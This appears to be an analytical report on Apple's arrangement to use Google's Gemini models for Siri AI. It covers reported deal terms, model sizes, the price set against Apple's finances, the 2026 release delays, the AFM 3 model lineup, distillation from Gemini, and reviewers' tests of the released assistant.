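The table separates what the companies have confirmed from what journalists have reported. Two of the reports, 9to5Mac's *Apple nears $1 billion Google deal for custom Gemini model* and the education company DeepLearning.AI's *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, summarize Bloomberg's work.

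| | Confirmed by Apple or Google | Reported from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Not disclosed | About $1 billion a year (Bloomberg); several billion over time (Financial Times) |
| Form of contract | "Collaboration" | A cloud computing contract (Financial Times) |
| Model | Based on Gemini | A custom model with 1.2 trillion parameters (Bloomberg) |
| Role in Siri | Helps power the personalized Siri | Planning and summarising (Bloomberg) |
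| Further training | Not disclosed | Apple fine-tunes Google's models (The Information) |
| Apple's own models | Apple continues "some of our own stuff" | A model with 1 trillion parameters, meant to replace Gemini eventually (Bloomberg) |

The price has somewhat better support than the other figures because the Financial Times spoke to its own source. "Several billion dollars" over several years is consistent with about one billion a year but is too vague to confirm that figure. The reported size of the model comes only from Bloomberg. Many later articles repeat both numbers as if Apple had announced them.

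Bloomberg reported that Gemini would handle Siri's planner and summariser functions, while Apple's models would keep some of the work. A *planner* decides which steps a request needs and in what order, and a *summariser* combines the results into an answer. For the flight question from the 2024 keynote, the planner would decide to search the user's mail and then look up the flight, and the summariser would turn the results into an arrival time. The first version could go wrong in both planning and summarising, but a better planner does not help if the mailbox search returns last year's booking.

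### Why 1.2 trillion parameters proves little

Bloomberg put Apple's own server model at 150 billion parameters, which is plausible because Apple compared it with Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. If that figure is right, Google's custom model would be eight times as large.

Having eight times as many parameters would not make a model eight times as good, or even guarantee that it was better. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and scored about 44 percent on MMLU, the multiple-choice test that Apple used for its own models. Apple's 2025 on-device model has 3 billion parameters and scored 64 percent, even after Apple had compressed it to fit on a phone. By then, developers had learned to train small models on far more text and to choose that text better. They had also become much better at the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and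 use tools.

The total parameter count also doesn't show how many parameters the model uses for each token. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model like Apple's 2025 server model, uses only about 17 billion of its 109 billion parameters per token. If Google's model is built the same way, as many very large models are, it might need only a small fraction of the computation per token that the total suggests. Neither Google nor Bloomberg's sources said how many parameters it uses per token.

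Parameter counts are a much better guide to the hardware a model needs. At the 3.56 bits per parameter that Apple used for its 2025 server model, 150 billion parameters take up about 67 gigabytes of memory, and 1.2 trillion take up about 534. A model of the larger size has to be spread over many more chips, which have to exchange results as they work. The reported size therefore helps explain why Apple might want Google's cloud as well as its model.

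Size is also a poor way to judge Apple's prospects of replacing Gemini. Apple's model team was reportedly working on a 1-trillion-parameter model, nearly as large as Google's, that it hoped to have ready in 2026. But Apple would still have to match the quality of Google's training, and by then it had lost the head of the team and several senior researchers.

### The price in proportion

A fee of $1 billion a year is small for Apple, whose operations brought in $53.9 billion in cash in the last quarter of 2025. That is about $590 million a day, so less than two days of cash would be enough to cover the annual fee.

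| Compared with | Amount | The fee as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's capital spending, year to September 2025 | $12.7 billion | about 8% |
| Alphabet's capital spending in 2024 | about $53 billion | about 2% |
| Google's yearly payments to Apple for search | over $20 billion | under 5% |

Comparing the fee with capital spending is imprecise, because a fee like this is normally a running cost. Apple may also have to pay for servers, depending on the contract. But even if the real cost were three times the reported one, it would be far below what Google spends to remain a leader in AI.

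The fall in Apple's capital spending in the quarter to December 2025 can't be attributed to the Google deal. Spending was $2.37 billion, 19 percent less than a year before, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Payments to Acquire Property, Plant, and Equipment of Apple Inc*. On the January investor call, Samik Chatterjee of JP Morgan asked whether the Google partnership changed Apple's plans for its own cloud. Kevan Parekh, the finance chief, wouldn't discuss the arrangement. He said Apple uses a mixture of its own and other companies' data centres, so it was "hard to read into the CapEx and draw any conclusions". He also said that spending the year before had included building out Private Cloud Compute, according to the transcript in Snell's *This is Tim* (2026).

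Google pays to be the default search engine in Safari, Apple's web browser, and Gruber puts the amount at more than $20 billion a year. He describes the Gemini deal as equivalent to a 5 percent cut in that income, and considers the price "such a steal" that he can't see why Google agreed. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* credits Apple with skillfully playing Google, OpenAI and Anthropic against each other.

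Google gets more than the fee, however. Kahn and Nolan mention access to about 1.5 billion iPhone users and a possible share of revenue from purchases made through Siri, although nobody has confirmed the revenue share. They also quote Bank of America analysts, who thought the deal should strengthen investors' confidence in Google's search distribution. Google pays $20 billion a year for that distribution, so if the deal helps to preserve it, the $1 billion fee may be the smallest part of the deal's value to Google.

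### Was Apple forced, or did it choose?

One common explanation of the deal is that Apple could not build a good enough model and had to buy one. Another is that Apple had come to see the model as a component, like a phone's display, which it could buy from a competitor without losing what makes its products distinctive.

Several commentators saw the deal as an admission of failure. Nusca (2026), in *Apple will use Google Gemini to power Siri*, called the joint statement a "painful acknowledgement" that Apple's own AI was not the most capable. Gruber also found the statement's wording odd, arguing that a foundation does not need a foundation, so Apple had in effect revealed that its Foundation Models lacked one. Kahn and Nolan found it worrying that a company known for making its own key technology had relied first on OpenAI and then on Google. Daniel Newman, an analyst at the Futurum Group,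 told them that 2026 was a "make-or-break year" for Apple, even though its user base normally lets it take its time.

State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* revisits the publication's own 2024 prediction that Apple's research would speed up the move to personal AI on people's own devices. It says that the trend arrived without Apple's research driving it, and that Apple "ended up renting the frontier".

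The order of events supports these critics. Craig Federighi relaxed Apple's ban on outside models only after the personalized Siri had failed. Apple then developed Linwood alongside Glenwood and chose the outside technology. It had also spent two years training its own model for Siri and kept a team working on a replacement for Gemini, which it would be unlikely to do if it saw no need for its own model.

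When an analyst asked in January how Apple had chosen Google, Tim Cook, then chief executive, repeated the joint statement's claim that Google's technology was the most capable foundation. Another analyst asked how Apple's models would differ from those of its partners, and Cook said to think of the new Siri "as a collaboration with Google". Fortune (2026) dismissed Apple executives' answers about AI as "canned nonanswers", and Cook did add almost nothing to the joint statement.

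Cook was more forthcoming about Apple's strategy on his last investor call, in July (transcribed in Snell, 2026, *One last time, this is Tim*). He said Apple was set apart by its fast memory, power-efficient chips and "deep on-device intelligence". Apple had created the best hardware for AI, he claimed, "whether using Apple Intelligence, including Siri AI, or third-party offerings". On this view, Apple makes money when people run AI on its devices, and it matters less who trained the model. Cook had an obvious interest in presenting a weakness as a strategy, but the claim fits how Apple has spent its money for years, including before Siri failed.

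The closest precedent is search. Apple never built its own search engine, and Kahn and Nolan note that this has not hurt its growth. Dan Ives of Wedbush, an investment firm, also viewed the Google deal favourably, calling it "a stepping stone to accelerate its AI strategy". But unlike in search, where Google pays Apple, Apple pays Google for Gemini. The model behind Siri also has to choose actions inside Apple's own apps, which a search engine does not, so replacing it would mean testing all of those actions again.

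Hamza Mudassir, who teaches strategy at the University of Cambridge, told Kahn and Nolan that Apple might be struggling to fit a capable model into a phone because of the power it would use and the heat it would produce. He said the partnership would give Apple time to solve this and would get Wall Street "off its back". He also suggested that Google had won partly because it owned its cloud and could give better guarantees about privacy and intellectual property than OpenAI or Anthropic. Both ideas are informed speculation, and the second fits poorly with the 2025 reports that all three suppliers were to provide models for Apple's own servers.

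Apple's failure explains why it went looking for an outside model in 2025. By then it had promised the features, advertised them, postponed them and been sued over them, and its own model was losing in tests. It could hardly have waited several more years to catch up. Keeping its capital spending low afterwards looks much more like a choice. With $145 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2025, Apple could have bought Google's model for the short term and also spent heavily to replace it. Instead, it seems to have decided that a small team and a modest budget were enough for the long term.

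Apple reportedly turned away from the supplier it had favoured because the fee was too high, which a desperate buyer might not have done. Reece thought this was a mistake, writing that it was "not the time to be cheap" and that Apple needed the best model whatever it cost. Gruber answered that the difference between Gemini and Claude was tiny compared with the gap between either and the existing Siri, so Apple could sensibly take the better offer. If he is right, Apple needed to buy a model but had real freedom to choose which one.

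Apple's freedom to switch suppliers may shrink. Olson (2026), in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google*, warns that Apple risks relying too heavily on a competitor and giving it leverage. In November, before the announcement, Gruber had argued that a quiet deal would let Apple switch suppliers without explaining itself, but the companies have since made the partnership public. If Google asks for much more when the contract is up for renewal, Apple will need either a competitive model of its own or another willing supplier. The $20 billion search arrangement gives Apple some leverage too, since Google has a great deal to lose if relations deteriorate.

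## What Apple released in 2026 and what it says about the causes

Even with the Google deal in place, Apple missed its reported target of releasing the new Siri with iOS 26.4 in March 2026 and didn't release it until September.

### The missed spring release

Bloomberg reported on 11 February that Siri was taking too long to respond and mishandling some requests in tests, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Beta Launches Without Apple Intelligence Siri Features* (2026). The iOS 26.4 beta came out a few days later without the new Siri. The finished update, which Intelligibberish's *iOS 26.4 Ships Without Gemini-Powered Siri* dates to 24 March, didn't include it either.

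Apple told CNBC that the new Siri was still coming in 2026 and did not call this a delay. MacRumors pointed out that Apple had never publicly promised a more specific date. Only unnamed sources mentioned the March target or the faults, but they were right that the features would miss iOS 26.4 and might have to wait for iOS 27.

If they were also right about the faults, the delay is useful evidence about the causes. Thurrott's *Apple’s Big Siri Update May Not Be Ready for iOS 26.4* cites an earlier report by Mark Gurman that iOS 26.4 would bring a Siri powered by Gemini, with a fuller overhaul in iOS 27. By February, then, Apple had a new design, new Siri leadership and an agreement to use a stronger model, but its assistant was still slow and unreliable.

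### What Apple released, and for whom

Apple again promised all three abilities from 2024 when it unveiled Siri AI on 8 June. Siri would find a hotel confirmation number in an old email, answer questions about what was on the screen, and edit and share a set of photos. Apple also added answers from the web, a separate app for past conversations, and a camera mode that can split a restaurant bill.

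Siri AI worked only in English until late October. The June announcement excluded iPhones and iPads in the European Union from the initial release, although people there could use Siri AI on a Mac, Apple Watch or Vision Pro. The announcement also excluded China entirely while Apple dealt with regulatory requirements. Even where Apple had released Siri AI, many people were still waiting for it a week later, according to MacDailyNews' *Siri AI is live, and a lot of people are still waiting* (2026).

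On phones, Siri AI requires an iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, or any iPhone 16 or later. These include all the phones covered by the class action settlement, so Americans who bought one in 2024 for the personalized Siri eventually got a version of it, if they still had the phone.

### The five models

Siri AI runs on the third generation of Apple Foundation Models, which Apple described in a research post in June.

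| Model | Where it runs | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | General work; 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On the most capable devices | Expressive voices and better dictation; 20 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's chips, in Private Cloud Compute | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple's chips, in Private Cloud Compute | Making and editing pictures |
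| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, under Private Cloud Compute | Complex reasoning and tasks that need several tools |

At a press event on 8 June, Craig Federighi described a system around the models much like the one Apple had outlined in 2024, with a semantic index, a toolbox of app actions and software to coordinate them. But MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* (2026) reports that Apple rebuilt the search index and made it more comprehensive.

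Core Advanced has almost seven times as many parameters as the older on-device models, which would normally be too many for a phone. Apple therefore keeps the full model in the phone's flash storage, where photos and apps are, and loads only the parts it needs into memory, which contain 1 to 4 billion parameters. If Apple stores each parameter in two bits, as it did with its 2025 model, the full model takes up 5 gigabytes and the loaded parts take up 0.25 to 1 gigabyte.

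Flash storage is much slower than memory, so Core Advanced selects which parts of the network to load after reading the whole request and changes them only occasionally while it writes. Other parts stay in memory for every request, so there is less to load. An ordinary mixture of experts may use different parts for each token. If a phone could read 2 gigabytes a second from storage, loading half a gigabyte would take a quarter of a second, which is tolerable once per request but far too slow for every token.

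Core Advanced is clever engineering, but it probably didn't make the personalized Siri possible, because an iPhone 15 Pro gets Siri AI without it. Core Advanced runs only on devices such as the iPhone Air or iPhone 17 Pro, and Apple credits it with better voices and dictation.

Apple's graders compared answers from the new models with those from its 2025 models. Apple gives two percentages, and the remainder is "no preference."

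| New model and task | Preferred new | No preference | Preferred 2025 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core, text | 45.6% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| Cloud, text | 64.7% | 26.6% | 8.7% |
| Cloud, understanding images | 37.8% | 52.6% | 9.6% |

The server model improved far more than the small on-device one. When graders preferred one text response over another, they chose the new server model 88 percent of the time and the new on-device model 66 percent. Apple also reports that overall satisfaction with answers was about 36 percent higher for Cloud than for the 2025 server model, and about 10 percent higher again for Cloud Pro. If those figures are comparable, nearly three-quarters of the total gain came with Cloud, which runs on Apple's own chips.

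In the post, Apple doesn't compare the new models with any competitor's, although it had compared its 2025 models with GPT-4o and others. It also gives no score for finding the right email or completing a task across several apps. Apple says Cloud Pro is meant for work with several tools, so the model's advantage in such work may be much larger than 10 percent.

### How much of this is Gemini?

The January statement that the new models would be "based on" Gemini left open how Apple would use it. At the June press event, Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, largely settled the question for four of the five models. According to the transcript in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, Apple trained them on proprietary data and refined them using outputs from Google's most capable Gemini models. (The transcript has "outwards", almost certainly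 a mishearing of "outputs".)

That is distillation, which Apple had already used with its own larger models as teachers. It has not published the details of how it used Gemini, but a simple version might work like this:

1. Apple creates an invented mailbox with two flight bookings, one of them cancelled, and a request to find out when the flight lands.
2. Gemini searches the mailbox, picks the valid booking, looks up the flight and writes an answer.
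3. Software or a human checks the result and discards it if it is wrong.
4. Apple's smaller model trains on the successful examples until it can carry out similar steps itself.

Apple's annotators had produced examples like these by correcting a model's mistakes one at a time. A stronger model can produce many more with fewer corrections. But it can't make the invented mailbox more realistic unless Gemini also helps write the emails.

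Cloud Pro's origin is less clear. Subramanya did not include it among the models that Apple had refined in this way, and said only that its quality was similar to Google's best Gemini models. In its research post, Apple describes all five models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and says they "shared a common initial foundation", but doesn't explain what the foundation was. Cloud Pro may be a version of Gemini that Google adapted for Apple. That would fit Bloomberg's earlier report of a custom model with 1.2 trillion parameters, but neither company has confirmed it.

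At the same event Federighi said that Apple uses "none of the models that Google deploys to their customers". This and the January statement can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because Federighi's covers only models that Google's customers use. A version of Gemini made for Apple would not be one of them, nor would an Apple model trained on Gemini's answers.

Federighi also said that Apple does not use the infrastructure Google uses to provide models to its customers. This too is true only in a narrow sense, because Cloud Pro runs in Google's cloud. Google supplies the data centre, but the servers operate under Apple's Private Cloud Compute rules.

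Some of the confusion comes from the name. Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*, points out that Google uses "Gemini" for both its models and the assistant on Android phones. Federighi ruled out any use of the assistant and said that Siri AI gets its facts about current events from a service Apple built, not from Google Search.

### Tests of the released version

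The largest independent test came in the week of the release, when the technology writer David Pogue, who had used the beta all summer, tried 125 requests on the finished version. Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, says the results included "some surprising successes and a few failures". Snell thinks the failures showed that Apple needs to connect Siri to more apps, including Health.

Robby Walker reportedly told his staff in March 2025 that the first version worked between two-thirds and 80 percent of the time. At 75 percent, about 31 of 125 requests would fail, which is more than most people would call "a few". This suggests that Siri improved, but Pogue chose his own requests, and nobody outside Apple knows how difficult Walker's were.

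Pogue also published a log of his ordinary use, *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026), which is the better guide to *personal context* because he needed the answers. While packing, he asked his watch "what time's the flight again?" and got the airline, flight number and departure time. This is close to the flight question in Apple's 2024 demonstration, but easier, since Siri did not have to work out who his mother was or check when the plane would land.

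Between a Wednesday evening and dinner the next day, Pogue asked Siri seven times to find something in his own data, and it succeeded six times. It found his hotel membership number, an email about his wife's conference registration, and the job that a new acquaintance had mentioned in a message. It also used his photos to identify a restaurant from an earlier trip. It failed to find a photo of Pogue with Tim Cook, whom he had not named in his photo library.

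Six out of seven is a good result but a very small sample. An assistant that worked only 75 percent of the time would get at least six out of seven about 44 percent of the time. Pogue also picked a busy day to show what Siri could do.

Other users report similar successes. In *Siri Successes and Failures*, a log from late October, podfeet (2026) asked Siri about any past donation to a certain app. Siri found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder to donate. In *iOS 27 Review*, Moren (2026) asked about a pool party his wife had texted him about. Siri gave the date and the guests, and correctly identified someone with an ambiguous name because their partner's name appeared nearby. Moren's review is weaker evidence about the finished software because it came out on release day and draws on months with the beta.

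Examples of *onscreen awareness* are fewer but encouraging. When Pogue looked at a new photo and said "Send this to Nicki", Siri sent it to his wife. Moren had Siri add a flight to his calendar from a web page he was viewing. Each request combined two of the promised abilities, because Siri had to work out what was on the screen and then act on it.

*Actions* seem to be the least dependable of the three. While driving, Moren asked for a podcast's episode about the American Revolution, and Siri found and played it. In the October log, Siri usually created reminders and sent messages through the Telegram app, but it sometimes refused. It might insist that the user unlock the phone before it would create a reminder, or reply that it could not send a Telegram. The author could find no pattern in when it refused to create reminders.

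Some simple commands also became slower. The same author waited 5 to 10 seconds for Siri to relay a command to open the garage. In *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, Heer (2026) called the new Siri "*really* capable" but found that it took several seconds to pause audio, which he thought should be instant. In November, *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* (Stinson, 2026) reported complaints about lists and smart-home commands.

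A likely reason is that the older software could match "pause" to a fixed command, while a language model must interpret the request and choose a function. Apple has not confirmed this. If it is right, the rebuilt design removed the need to choose between two halves of Siri but made some of the easiest requests slower. Stinson also explains how to switch back to "Siri Classic", so Apple has not fully dropped the older assistant.

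The June beta had already shown much the same strengths. Cult of Mac (2026) adapted examples from Apple's presentation to a reviewer's own data, and nearly all worked as well as Apple's had. *The New Siri AI* judged the beta "solid" on personal context and "competent" at actions, with some bugs. Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better* found that onscreen awareness mostly worked but that Siri could not find completed reminders about calling an accountant. In October, according to the podfeet log, Siri did find a completed reminder. Apple may have fixed the problem over the summer, though one success on another person's phone doesn't establish that.

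Reviewers thought less of the models. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) found them "subpar compared to the competition" and could not see Siri AI replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple questions. He still called the product "a breath of fresh air" because it is built into the device and can use the user's personal context and work with their apps. These were also the main advantages Apple claimed for the personalized Siri in 2024.

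### What changed between the two versions

The first version failed and Siri AI works reasonably well, so the differences between them are possible explanations for the failure.

| | First version, March 2025 | Siri AI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Language-model abilities added to the existing Siri | Siri rebuilt on large language models |
| Search | Semantic index | Rebuilt, more comprehensive index |
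| Models | Apple's own | Four models refined with Gemini's outputs, plus Cloud Pro |
| Computing power | Apple's chips for running the models | Apple's chips, plus Nvidia chips in Google's cloud |
| Leadership | Siri and its models under Giannandrea, iOS under Federighi | All three under Federighi |
| Time since the June 2024 announcement | 9 months | 27 months |
| Training foundation models on users' private data | No, according to Apple | No, according to Apple |
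| Storing requests sent to Private Cloud Compute | No, according to Apple | No, according to Apple |

Apple says in its research post that it also "significantly scaled" the new models' initial training, using Google's latest AI chips, but it gives no figures.

The two privacy rules stayed the same, so they cannot have made a personalized Siri impossible. Pogue's requests show that Siri can find things in a real mailbox even though Apple did not train its foundation models on its users' mail, but Siri might have done better if it had been trained on real mail.

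An iPhone 15 Pro can run Siri AI with the same memory and processor it had in 2024. Its limited memory was therefore not an absolute barrier either, provided that servers could do enough of the processing. But the on-device model has improved since then, so this doesn't show that the 2024 model was good enough.

The other causes are much harder to separate, because the design, search index, models, computing power and leadership all changed, and the public has seen only the combined result. Nobody outside Apple knows whether the old design would have worked with the new models, or the new design with the 2025 models.

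The missed spring release offers a little evidence about the causes of the delay. If Bloomberg's sources were right, Apple had already changed the design, the leadership and probably the models by February 2026, but Siri was still slow and mishandled requests, so those changes were not enough without more time for testing and repairs. Computing power may also have been part of the problem. The slow responses could mean that Apple did not yet have the right servers, and it announced only in June that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's cloud.

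Viticci's low opinion of the models is evidence that Apple did not need the best model to deliver most of what it had promised. But weak models could still have been a cause of the first failure. Apple's graders strongly preferred the new server model to the 2025 one, and an assistant may need a certain level of ability to handle tasks with several steps reliably. The 2025 model could have been below that level and the 2026 model above it, though still behind its competitors.

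Apple may also have been willing to release a less reliable product. Walker had said that competitors might have launched the first version as it was, and by 2026 Apple was under far more pressure to release something. The beta label is not evidence of that willingness, because Apple had used the same label in 2024. To settle the question, Apple would have to publish the success rates of both versions on the same requests.

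Distillation also makes the privacy comparison less clear, because it may pass on some of what Google learned from its own users' chats. Apple's promise covers only Apple's users, so Apple could benefit from those chats without breaking it.
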